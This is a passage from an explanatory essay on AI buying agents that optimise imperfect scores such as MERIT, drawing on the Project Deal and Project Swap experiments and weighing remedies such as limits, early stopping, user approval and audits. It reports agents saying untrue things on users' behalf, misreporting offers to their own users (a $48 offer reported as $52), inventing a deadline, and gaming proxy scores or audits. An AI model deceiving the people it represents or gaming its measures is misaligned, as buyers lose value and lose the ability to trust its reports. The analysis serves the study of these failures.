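Here *P* is the agreed price, *W* is the most the buyer will pay, *C* is the seller's cost and *P*₀ is the seller's opening price. CS, or consumer surplus, is the buyer's share of the bargaining room. NP, or negotiation power, measures how far the buyer moved the price from the opening quote towards the seller's cost. AR, the acquisition ratio, measures how closely the product the buyer got matches the one the buyer wanted. A program calculates it by turning the text for each product into a long list of numbers and comparing the two lists. Identical products get an AR of 1, and less similar ones score lower.

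To choose the weights α, β and γ, Oh and colleagues recruited 180 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each rater read 20 pairs of negotiations between language models and chose the better one in each pair from the buyer's point of view. In the first ten pairs, both buyers got the product they wanted, at different prices. In one example, the buyers paid $500 and $450 for the same DSLR camera. In the other ten pairs, the products differed, so raters had to weigh a lower price against a less suitable product.

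The researchers assumed that the probability of a rater preferring negotiation 1 to negotiation 2 is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

where *d* is the first negotiation's score minus the second's. They found the weights that best predicted the raters' choices and rescaled them to add up to 3. This gave 1.01 for consumer surplus, 0.88 for negotiation power and 1.10 for similarity.

MERIT matched the raters' choices better than profit alone did, with an area under the curve of 0.80 against 0.68. If a rater chose negotiation 1 in one pair and negotiation 2 in another, the area under the curve is the probability that the score favours negotiation 1 more strongly in the first pair. Guessing would give 0.5. The difference suggests that people care about which product the buyer gets as well as how much the buyer saves, so an agent that considers only profit will sometimes choose deals that people think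 are worse.

The true agreement may be a little lower. Oh and colleagues appear to have measured it on the same answers they used to fit the weights, although this should matter little with only three weights and up to 3,600 comparisons. Their check for careless raters could matter more. They kept only people who gave the expected answer in at least seven of the first ten pairs. Those pairs had the same product at different prices, so the expected answer was presumably the cheaper deal. If so, the check also excluded careful raters who preferred a negotiation for some other reason, such as its tone.

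### How MERIT can mislead an agent

MERIT is still a proxy, even though its weights come from human choices. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $500 for a camera that costs the seller $300, and the seller opens at $600. Each dollar off the price raises the score by

1.0139/200 + 0.8812/300 ≈ 0.0080

The seller also has a second camera with the same cost and opening price but a similarity of 0.80 instead of 0.95. Choosing it lowers the score by 1.1049 × 0.15, or about 0.166, which a discount of about $21 would offset. An agent that maximises MERIT will therefore take the second camera if it is $25 cheaper, even for a photographer whose lenses don't fit it.

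The size of this discount also depends on the seller's cost, even though that cost doesn't affect what a camera is worth to the buyer. If both cameras cost the seller $400 instead of $300, the bargaining room is smaller, so each dollar is a larger share of it. A discount of only $12 is then enough to make the agent choose the worse match.

The opening price can distort the score too. If a camera costs the seller $300, a seller who opens at $600 and settles at $450 gives the buyer a MERIT of 1.80. A seller who opens at $900 and settles at $484 produces the same score, although the buyer pays $34 more. An agent that uses MERIT to choose between sellers could therefore favour one that inflated its opening price.

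Ordinary increases in the opening price may not be enough to cause this problem. When Oh and colleagues raised a camera's opening price from $520 to $550, the average price that Gemini 1.5 Pro paid rose from $432 to $445. This was a worse deal for the buyer, and the buyer's MERIT score correctly fell from 2.38 to 2.18.

The survey also provided little evidence about whether people value a big price reduction for its own sake. For any one product, a lower final price raises consumer surplus and negotiation power in a fixed proportion, so only differences between products could help separate the weights of the two measures.

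### Similar descriptions and suitable products

The similarity figures in AgoraBench are lower than those in the example above. The product the buyer wants always gets 1, and no substitute gets more than 0.79. But some of the rankings are odd. A budget smartphone gets 0.77 as a replacement for a flagship smartphone, and a gaming smartphone gets 0.74, though many buyers would find the gaming phone closer to what they wanted. A mini drone gets 0.74 as a replacement for a professional drone, while a folding bike gets only 0.60 as a replacement for a mountain bike. The program compares text, which doesn't include how a particular buyer plans to use the product.

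Similarity is also needed to offset a gap in the rest of the score, which doesn't adjust the buyer's budget to the product. In one of AgoraBench's camera markets, the buyer is told that it has a budget of $550 and is "eager to buy a DSLR camera". The DSLR costs the seller $500 and has an opening price of $750, while an action camera costs the seller $150 and opens at $300. The formula in the agent's prompt uses the same budget whichever camera the agent buys, as if the buyer would pay up to $550 for an action camera.

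| Deal | CS | NP | AR | MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSLR camera, $530 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 2.29 |
| Action camera, $170 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 2.38 |

Suppose an action camera is really worth $150 to this buyer. Switching from the DSLR to the action camera would then turn a $20 surplus into a $20 loss while raising the score, which would be drift. This example follows from the formula and the market's figures, and it assumes a seller would accept both prices.

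The raters weren't the buyers, so they can't determine what an action camera is worth to the buyer. They didn't spend their own money or have to use the product. For smartphones, for example, they read instructions describing a buyer who was eager to get a flagship phone but could sometimes buy something else. Their answers show what strangers think such a buyer should prefer, and the fitted weights apply that average opinion to everyone.

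The raters read whole conversations, but MERIT's three components depend only on prices and products. An honest negotiation and a dishonest one that end in the same deal therefore get the same score, even if the buyer objects to deception. Eight of the nine market conditions allow agents to deceive each other. Among markets with a single product, the five buyer models averaged 1.20 where deception was not allowed and 1.27 where it was, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. Oh and colleagues warn that tuning agents to succeed under these rules could make them more likely to lie in real negotiations.

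### Telling agents to maximise MERIT

Oh and colleagues next gave the buyer agents the MERIT formula and told them to maximise their score. An agent can't calculate its own score because the seller's cost is private, so the researchers prompted it to assume the lowest realistic cost and update that estimate as the seller made concessions.

They compared this prompt with an ordinary one that asked the model to reason before each move, and with a fixed schedule of offers that rose steadily from 50% to 100% of the buyer's budget. The table gives results against a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller in single-product markets. Profit is the budget minus the price, or zero if there was no deal.

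| Buyer | Method | MERIT | Deals | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Ordinary prompt | 1.85 | 99.6% | $22.50 |
| GPT-5.1 | Fixed schedule | 1.42 | 50.4% | $25.10 |
| GPT-5.1 | MERIT prompt | 2.03 | 99.1% | $30.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ordinary prompt | 1.46 | 99.8% | $6.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed schedule | 1.86 | 67.1% | $40.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MERIT prompt | 1.78 | 99.8% | $19.60 |

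Both models earned much higher profits with the MERIT prompt than with the ordinary prompt, so the improvement is not just an artifact of the score. But these markets had only one product, and its similarity was always 1, so the agents could not save money by buying something less suitable, which is where MERIT is most likely to mislead them.

GPT-5.1's results also show that MERIT favors closing deals. The fixed schedule earned slightly more profit per negotiation than the ordinary prompt but got a much lower MERIT, because half of its negotiations failed. A failed negotiation scores zero, while a deal for the product the buyer wanted scores at least 1.10 out of 3, even if the buyer pays its maximum price and gains nothing. Oh and colleagues chose the zero as an assumption about how bad it is to fail to agree. The survey compared negotiations with agreed prices, so the raters' choices give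 little support to such a large reward for closing.

In markets with four products, the MERIT prompt raised the average score of six newer models from 1.54 to 1.79. The evidence that people would prefer these deals is weaker. Oh and colleagues scored the deals with MERIT and separately used another language model, Gemma 3 27B, to judge which of two negotiations was better for the buyer. It chose the MERIT-prompted agent over the ordinary one, usually in 70% to 83% of cases. The researchers didn't collect new human ratings. A language model might favour the same kinds of deal as MERIT does, including ones the buyer would regret.

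Some of the improvement probably has little to do with MERIT's account of what buyers want. The researchers also had a Gemini model write a prompt without the formula, instructing the agent to consider the seller's likely cost, apparent flexibility and possible reaction to the next offer. With a single product, this prompt raised GPT-4o's MERIT score from 1.12 to 1.64, compared with 1.61 for the MERIT prompt. With four products, the two prompts were again almost equal, at 1.57 and 1.56. The formula may have helped mainly by making the agent think about the seller and so bargain better.

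Oh and colleagues also trained a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, to imitate buyers in negotiations that the raters had preferred. In markets with four products, its MERIT rose from 0.99 to 1.46 and its deal completion rate from 65% to 93%. The model learned from human choices without receiving the formula, but the researchers still used the formula to judge it.

To test for drift, researchers could take a series of agents, each better than the last at maximizing MERIT, let them bargain in markets with several products, and ask new raters to compare their deals. If MERIT predicted people's choices well for the weaker agents and badly for the stronger ones, the agents would be exploiting its errors. Asking people about their own purchases would be an even better test.

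### Agents trading people's belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to that. In December 2025 the company created a marketplace for 69 employees at its San Francisco office, who each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, what prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agents to behave. Their answers became the agents' prompts. The agents then advertised items, haggled and closed deals on the messaging service Slack without being able to consult the people they represented.

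The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. One of the Opus-only markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants exchanged the goods afterward. The 782 deals across all four markets are useful for comparing the models, although most never led to an exchange.

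Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two markets, Opus earned sellers an estimated $2.68 more per item and saved buyers an estimated $2.45, fairly large effects for goods with a median price of $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that the estimates could be somewhat too high if Opus agents also found better opportunities to trade.

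Participants' own opinions were much less clear. Before learning which market was real, they saw the results of all four and ranked what they had bought and sold in each. In the two mixed markets, 28 of them had Opus in one and Haiku in the other.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
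| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |
| Which results people ranked higher | Opus 17, Haiku 11 | 0.345 |

A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect, so the last two results could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated each deal's fairness on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06.

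Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got worse deals without noticing. That may be right, but a survey of 28 people is too small to show much about how often better prices led to results people preferred. In a larger group, the share preferring Opus could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 76%. If the true share were 61%, as in this sample, researchers would need about 170 people to have a good chance of detecting a preference for Opus.

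The money at stake was also small compared with everything else people were judging. Each participant averaged about 5.7 deals per market, as buyer or seller. At roughly $2.50 a deal, the stronger model's price advantage comes to about $15. Someone could reasonably give up $15 to have a bicycle instead of a box of books, so a participant might notice the better prices and still rank the Haiku results higher.

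The number of deals is an imperfect measure too. Opus made two more deals per person, but a person is better off with an extra purchase only if they wanted the item and the price was right.

If drift were strong in this market, people would probably have preferred the weaker model's results despite its worse prices. They instead favored Opus's results 17 to 11, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of harder bargaining over price. Opus may also have been better at working out what people wanted, which could have hidden any harm from the bargaining. Participants also ranked the results before collecting the goods, so they hadn't yet found any defects or disappointments that would emerge with use.

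### A second snowboard

When participants met to exchange their goods, one found that his agent had bought him the exact model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic calls this "a bit uncanny" and cites it as an example of how accurately Claude had modelled his preferences. Claude had found a product that suited him, but a second one was probably worth much less to him than the first.

A similarity measure like MERIT's would have missed this problem. If the buyer had asked for a snowboard like his own, the duplicate would have received a perfect score of 1. The purchase would also have counted as a completed deal, and a good price would have made it look even more successful. None of these measures accounts for what the buyer already has.

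The mistake seems more likely to have come from a lack of information than from pushing too hard on price. A person buying for himself would have remembered the snowboard, but his agent had only a short interview to go on and couldn't ask him anything later. One mistaken purchase isn't enough to tell how common such mistakes are, but it shows that a deal can look right by every available measure and still be poor.

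Other participants cared about things that prices don't reflect. One told the interviewer that the market would be "with my coworkers", so it was important to seem nice and not like a haggler. For this person, saving $2.45 by pressing a colleague might have made the deal worse. Another told the agent to spend up to $5 on a gift for itself, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. An agent that only maximized the buyer's surplus would not have bought them, even though she had asked for such a gift.

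Agents also said untrue things on people's behalf. In an exchange about borrowing a colleague's dog for a day, one agent said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. The visit still went ahead, and the excuse wouldn't have affected any of the price comparisons.

### When aggressive instructions make no difference

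Participants could tell their agents how hard to bargain, which gives a rough test of what happens when a buyer asks an agent to push harder on price. One participant asked their agent to negotiate hard and open with very low offers. Claude read all the interviews and identified the aggressive instructions, and Anthropic then compared the results of the agents that received them with everyone else's.

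Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more per item, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Aggressive sellers had no statistically significant advantage in whether their items sold. The items they did sell went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also told the interviewer they wanted asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the price difference fell to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant.

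The agents hadn't ignored their instructions. One participant asked for the style of "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his agent kept it up throughout the market, even describing itself wiping away a tear as it bargained for the folding bike. A prompt could apparently change how Claude spoke much more easily than it could change the price Claude got.

This result is consistent with a prompt usually applying less optimisation pressure than training does. It can't show whether pressure would have caused drift, because the aggressive buyers didn't get lower prices. People also chose whether to bargain hard instead of being randomly assigned, and those who did may want different items or set different limits from those who didn't. Adjusting for asking prices removes only part of that difference.

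### Trading books with colleagues

Anthropic followed this with a more controlled experiment, which it describes in *Project Swap* (2026). Employees at six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded with one another to find everyone a book they would enjoy over the summer.

Participants also ranked ten books, so the company could compare each agent's ranking with the person's own. The agents put 61% of the 45 possible pairs in the right order, whereas guessing would get about half right. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

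With 61% agreement, an agent can still easily pursue the wrong book. If people's preferences and the agents' estimates roughly follow normal distributions, that level of agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. On average, a person would then prefer the agent's first choice to a typical book by only about a third as much as they would prefer their true favourite. This is the regressional failure from the office-chair example, with much less accurate estimates. Even if the agent bargained well enough to get its first choice, its user might like that book only slightly more than most.

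Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from the trades. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the participants. A longer conversation might therefore have helped people more than tougher bargaining. This would have been hard to tell from the trades alone, because an agent that wins the wrong book still looks successful by its own ranking.

The company then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. But this time the instructions seem to have had some effect. Agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The two experiments may be compatible, because rerunning the same markets makes a small effect easier to detect,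 and the participants in Project Deal had chosen their own instructions.

According to the same article, some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books they ranked lower so that every agent could get one. The article says participants gave their agents a ranked list before trading, but Anthropic says it used the participants' rankings to score how well the agents represented them. If the agents relied on their own estimates, some of these sacrifices may not have left their users worse off. With only 61% of pairs in the right order, an agent that gave up its second choice for its fourth would quite often have ended up with a book its user liked better.

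When the fourth choice really was worse, the agent's concession lowered its score, but the person might still have approved. Someone who would feel bad about leaving a colleague without a book might happily take their fourth choice, and a ruthless agent that won them a better book at a colleague's expense would have drifted from their preferences. But someone who had given away a favourite novel in the hope of getting another might feel that the agent had no right to be generous on their behalf.

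A ranking of books can't distinguish between these two people, because it contains nothing about their colleagues. A company's purchasing agent that made the same kind of concession to a supplier would probably be wasting the company's money. The simplest way to find out about the book traders would be to tell each of them which book their agent gave up and who got it, and ask whether they would have done the same.

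## Ways to keep the agent close to the buyer's interests

Telling the book traders what their agents gave up would help them only with the next trade. A buyer can act before a deal is made by restricting what the agent may trade away or making it ask before it agrees. Most of the theory behind these remedies comes from general work on AI objectives, and researchers have tested few of the remedies in negotiations.

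### Fixing the other terms first

The simplest remedy is to settle the non-price terms in advance and let the agent bargain only over price. If the building firm insists on a full-quality drill, the maker can lower its price from $110, but no lower than $90. At $90, the firm gets a deal worth $70, the best one available. More generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent leaves every unscored attribute unchanged, and the score values the other attributes as the buyer does, then any gain in the score is an equal gain in true value.

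Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to stop a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. The firm can specify the power of a drill's motor, but probably not everything that determines how long the drill lasts. The defence contracts that Carril and colleagues studied also had technical requirements, but these didn't prevent the extra overruns and delays in services and complex purchases, where requirements are hardest to write down.

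A limit also has to be at the right level. If the firm asks for a quality of at least 0.5, the agent will get exactly 0.5, at a price of $75, and the deal will be worth $55. A limit that is too strict also leaves the buyer worse off. The firm whose drills usually go missing would get a deal worth $30 if it insisted on full quality, but $40 if it accepted the worst drill. If the car buyer had ruled out any wait, she would have missed a $2,500 discount that left her $500 better off.

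Writing a limit into a prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to it. Zhu and colleagues told their buyer agents twice not to exceed the budget, the second time under the label "IMPORTANT", and every model still overspent at times. Bergemann and colleagues' prompt listed the agent's hard limits and required it to calculate its gain before making an offer, but their smaller model still made some sales at a loss after reinforcement learning.

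Ordinary software outside the model can enforce a limit more reliably. It can refuse to send any acceptance with a price above $36,500 or a delivery date after Friday, whatever the seller has said to the agent. This costs very little, but it works only for terms that the software can read from the offer, so it would not catch a seller who put a cheaper motor inside the same drill.

*PieArena* (2026), a collection of realistic negotiation cases for language models, includes a direct test of non-price limits. A buyer wants to purchase a site and must be free to use it in any way, but the seller insists on preserving its current use at any price. Their price limits overlap, so an agent that considers only money will see room for a deal, but the right decision is to walk away. The researchers use the case to screen models, keeping only those that walk away in every run. This tests whether an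 agent respects a limit it knows about. There seems to be no experiment on whether such limits give buyers better deals when sellers can change something else.

### Stopping before the highest score

If true value rises at first and then falls, the agent could stop near the peak, but someone has to locate the peak without measuring true value directly. Karwowski and colleagues found a geometric way to do this.

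Karwowski and colleagues represent each way of behaving in their simulated environments as a point. Its coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The score and the true goal are each represented by the direction in which they rise fastest. The researchers remove any part of these directions that no change in behaviour could follow, then measure the angle between them. If the angle is zero, the score and the goal rank every way of behaving identically. The larger the angle, the worse the score represents the goal.

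Suppose a deal for a drill has two terms, with dollars off the price on the horizontal axis and the maker's spending on quality on the vertical axis. If a score counts only price, it points along the horizontal axis. A dollar spent on quality is worth $2 to the building firm, so the firm's true preferences point two units up for every one across, about 63° from the score's direction.

The agent gets the first $20 off without affecting quality, so it moves exactly in the score's direction. After that, each dollar off the price removes a dollar's worth of quality from the drill, and the agent's path turns 45° away from the score's direction, toward lower quality. To decide whether to continue, the firm adds the angle between the next step and the score to the angle between the score and its true preferences. If the total is below 90°, the step can't hurt the firm. The total is 0° + 63° = 63°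 for the first $20 and 45° + 63° = 108° for further cuts, so the agent should stop at $90, which is the best deal.

Written as a formula, the rule is to stop at the first step where

(gain in score) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the score's direction)

Here θ is the largest angle the buyer thinks possible between the score and the true goal. In the drill example, the length is 1. Going from $90 to $60 gains $30 in score over a distance of 42.4. The ratio is 0.71, which is below sin 63° = 0.89.

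The buyer needs to know only a limit on how far the score could be from the true goal, not the goal itself. Karwowski and colleagues prove that their stopping point gives the best guaranteed result for every goal within that limit, as long as each step gains less score per unit of distance than the one before.

This guarantee makes the rule pessimistic. For the firm whose drills go missing, a dollar of quality is worth only 67 cents, so the true angle is 34°. The total for the second stretch is then 79°, so the agent should continue to $60, which gains the firm another $10. If the firm had set θ at 63° to be safe, the agent would have stopped at $90.

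In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented the rise and fall in true reward in every case, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. In about four cases in five, there was no decline to prevent, so stopping early could only reduce the reward. If the buyer sets θ too low, the agent may do as much harm as it would without the rule.

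Karwowski and colleagues also derive a version that uses a penalty. The agent maximises its score minus tan θ times its movement at right angles to the score's direction. For the building firm, tan θ is 2, so the penalty is $2 for each dollar of change in quality spending. Compared with the opening offer, the $90 deal now scores +$20 and the $60 deal scores −$10, which match the firm's actual gain and loss. Raising quality would incur the same penalty as lowering it, because a limit on the angle doesn't specify whether the buyer wants more quality or less.

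Nobody appears to have tried either version in a negotiation. A firm could estimate θ by having experts judge a sample of deals, but the agent would also have to detect changes in the unscored terms, since these count towards the distance moved. An agent that saw only prices would treat the whole path from $110 to $60 as a straight line in the right direction. The method therefore suits terms that a buyer can measure but struggles to value, and does not help with terms that nobody has listed.

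A developer who trains an agent on price could instead save copies of the agent throughout training, ask buyers to compare the deals each copy makes, and release the copy whose deals the buyers like best. This method is cruder and takes up buyers' time, but it doesn't require any geometry.

### Updating the score as the terms change

A score that suits the opening offer may not suit a later one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about the harm from an incomplete score assumes the score never changes. They also analyse a version in which a person inspects the results at regular intervals and can give the agent a new score or switch it off.

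One recommendation is for the person to score the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", meaning how much more true value the buyer would get if slightly more of the available resources went into that attribute. In the office-chair purchase, the maker can divide $100 between a price cut and durability. A dollar off the price is always worth $1 to the buyer, but the value of another dollar of durability depends on how much the maker is already spending on it.

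| Price cut | Spending on durability | Value of another $1 of durability | True value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $0.60 | $120 |
| $20 | $80 | $0.67 | $127 |
| $40 | $60 | $0.77 | $133 |
| $60 | $40 | $0.95 | $136 |
| $80 | $20 | $1.34 | $134 |

At the opening offer, true value is more sensitive to price than to the other term, so price is the right score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, within some distance of the current terms, improving such a score also improves true value. The two sensitivities become equal at a price cut of $64, where the firm does best.

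If the firm checks after every $20 of price cuts, it will notice at $80 that durability has become worth more than price, only about $2 past the best deal. But if it checks after every $50, it will let the agent continue at $50 and won't look again until $100, when the maker is spending nothing on durability and the chair is worth less to the firm than the opening offer.

The proof requires the terms to change slowly compared with how often the person checks. Since two programs can exchange many offers in a minute, it would make sense to schedule checks by the size of the concessions instead of at fixed times. The person must also be able to see the unscored terms and judge their sensitivities, and the agent must not interfere with changes to its score.

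Another condition is that the agent wastes nothing, meaning that whatever it takes from an unscored attribute goes into a scored one. Without this condition, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch the agent off immediately. A negotiation can easily break the condition, because the seller may keep some of the savings. Suppose the chair maker cuts $20 from durability but takes only $5 off the price. The agent's score improves, but the firm is about $8 worse off after one step, even though price was the right attribute to score.

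Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get their strongest result by combining updates with fixed terms. At each check, the person scores only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the agent leaves all the others unchanged. Under their assumptions, this eventually reaches the best possible outcome for the buyer. In the chair example, the firm would have to score price and durability together, so it would need to know how it values durability.

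These results are purely theoretical. The closest practical example is the Italian utility that got better work from suppliers once it counted their past performance as well as price. But the utility applied the new score to future contracts. In the middle of a negotiation, a seller that has already agreed to a cheaper, flimsier chair may refuse to change the terms.

### Settling for a good enough deal

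An agent could accept the first deal that reaches a target score instead of looking for the highest score. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. It makes most sense when very high scores are likely to be mistakes.

Suppose the firm's agent badly overrates one office chair in 1,000. It examines chairs one at a time and buys the first whose score is far enough above average.

| Score needed | Chairs examined, on average | True value above average |
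|---|---|---|
| $20 | 13 | $13 |
| $30 | 56 | $17 |
| $40 | 300 | $15 |
| $60 | 990 | $0 |

With a target of $60, the agent has misread nearly every chair that qualifies. A target of $30 gets the firm more value for much less searching. It also beats choosing the top-scoring chair out of 1,000, which was worth only $8 more than average. Satisficing therefore helps when the agent makes large errors. But if the agent never misread a description, every increase in the target would get the firm a better chair, and satisficing would waste good offers.

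Someone also has to choose the target, the result the agent will accept as good enough. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some agents satisficed by accident, accepting any price within budget, and their users paid more than necessary. A seller who learns the target can offer terms that only just meet it.

A modest price target won't protect a buyer from a seller who cuts quality first. An agent that accepts any drill for $95 or less gets a deal worth $65 if the maker doesn't change the quality, but one worth only $5 if the maker offers its worst drill at $95. The target reduces the agent's pressure on the seller, but the agent still lacks information about quality.

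No published experiment seems to have tested whether satisficing prevents drift in negotiations, but Project Swap provides some indirect evidence about how much buyers lose when their agents bargain less aggressively. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that 201 Anthropic employees took part, and that the company told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also try to get everyone a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from the company's cheapest model to its more powerful Opus made six times as much difference. Cooperating isn't the same as satisficing, but the small gap suggests that a buyer may lose little by asking an agent to push less hard.

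### Checking back with the buyer

The car buyer would have avoided her $1,500 loss if the agent had asked her about the ten-week wait. Suppose answering a message takes $5 worth of her attention. A policy of asking would then break even if one message in 300 prevented a mistake of that size.

An agent can check with the buyer once before closing, or whenever an offer changes a term that its score leaves out. A final check is simple and takes one message, but by then the agent may have spent an hour trading away things the buyer wanted. Asking about each change would have alerted the car buyer as soon as the dealer mentioned a later shipment. However, this approach requires the software to compare the full terms of successive offers, and it could produce many messages in a complicated purchase.

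Approval also takes time. At five minutes each, approving Honeywell's 2,500 automated negotiations would have taken more than 200 hours. An offer may expire while the buyer is asleep, and a seller who knows that the agent needs permission has less reason to believe the agent's limit is final. A firm could reduce these problems by requiring approval only for large contracts or unusual terms.

Pan and colleagues ran the most direct test of having agents check back with their users, with 11,200 simulated negotiations across eight models. A simulated user gave the agent initial guidance and answered its questions during the talks, and if the user rejected the final deal, the negotiation continued. Agents with a user to consult got higher payouts than agents without one, by 35.8% in a simple sale, 12.4% in a bicycle sale and only 1.4% in a car sale. When the user answered every message with a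 line such as "I'll leave it to you", payouts fell by 0.3%, so a buyer who approves deals without reading them will probably gain nothing from being consulted.

The users could not see the conversation between the two agents, so they had to rely on their own agent's account, which was sometimes misleading. One agent warned its user that it would finalise the deal in two minutes unless the user objected, although the game had no time limit. Another reported a $48 offer as $52. Misbehaviour towards the other side also roughly doubled when a user was present. It was not linked to better results, and it continued even with the user who left everything to the agent.

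A buyer should therefore see the offer itself as well as the agent's summary. Ordinary software could attach the offer to each request for approval. Pan and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't test whether consulting the user uncovers a missing term, because the payouts in their games covered everything the user cared about.

Evidence from another task suggests that building such checks into the software helps. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that shared resources on behalf of different users. When the agents placed a group food order, preventing an agent from ordering until it had read its messages rescued more failed orders than running the task again. Software could similarly block a negotiating agent until its buyer had replied.

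Buyers can also make the offers themselves and use AI only for advice. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) compares AI advisors, coaches and delegates in live three-person bargaining games. The coach comments on a participant's draft offer before the participant submits it. When buyers submit their own offers, the software can't close a deal they don't want, but they have to do much of the work that delegation was supposed to save them.

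### Lessons from lawyers

Human lawyers already have to choose which decisions to take back to a client. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome. The report cited two people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to 凤凰网. The agents might haggle over prices, settle customer-service disputes or negotiate a salary.

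Anthropic is considering how often an agent should check back during a negotiation and how suspicious it should be of other agents. The company wants it to be sceptical without becoming paranoid. A source told the newspaper that Anthropic had also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney.

A signed mandate would clarify what the buyer had authorised, and a good form might prompt her to think about delivery. But a form that asked only for a maximum price would not have helped the car buyer, because she would have signed the same instruction that caused the problem. The press accounts describe ideas under discussion, with no results yet on whether any of them improve deals.

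Colliander also describes a proposal from Anthropic's report on Project Swap. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their clients. That test is particularly relevant to drift because an agent could pass a bargaining exam and still pursue the wrong deal.

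The agents in Project Deal never asked for approval, and Anthropic said in a footnote that this did not reflect how it thinks agents should operate in the real world. If his agent had messaged him before closing, one participant would probably have mentioned that he already owned the snowboard.

### Auditing finished deals

Some failures appear only after the sale, as the overruns and delays on Turin's public works did. A buyer can audit an agent by recording how much each deal turned out to be worth and checking whether the highest-scoring deals were also the best in practice.

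The most informative audit would include a comparison group. The building firm could let its agent bargain as hard as possible on a random half of its orders and stop at a moderate price on the rest, then compare how long the drills last. If the true value of its deals has a standard deviation of $30, the firm would need about 140 deals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a $10 difference. A large company could realistically make that many deals. Someone buying one car could not, but a service such as CarEdge could pool the results of thousands of customers.

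Audits of this size can miss rare disasters. If one deal in 1,000 goes badly wrong, a random sample of 140 has an 87% chance of containing none of them. Complaints and returns are a better way to find these cases because unhappy buyers identify themselves. However, these signals miss harm that buyers don't notice or can't easily undo. The car buyer might rent a car for ten weeks and never contact the agent's developer.

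Satisfaction surveys have a similar weakness, because Project Deal's participants didn't seem to notice when a weaker model got them worse prices. Even among these volunteers from an AI company, only 52 of 69 finished the survey. Auditing prices would have caught the weaker bargaining but missed the duplicate snowboard, so a developer would need to check for both problems.

An audit can also test the agent's understanding before any deal takes place. In Project Swap, Anthropic did something similar by comparing the agents' book rankings with their users' own. A buyer and her agent could each rank ten sample deals, including a few with unusual delivery dates or warranties. If the agent ranks a cheap car with late delivery first and the buyer ranks it last, she can correct the score before the agent starts negotiating.

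No published study seems to use returns, complaints or buyers' later judgements to correct a negotiating agent. If developers try it, they will have to decide whether to train the agent on the audit results. Training on them could improve the score, but the agent would then be optimizing for the audit itself. An agent rewarded for avoiding returns might learn to choose drills that break just after the return period ends, and the firm would need some other measure to detect this.
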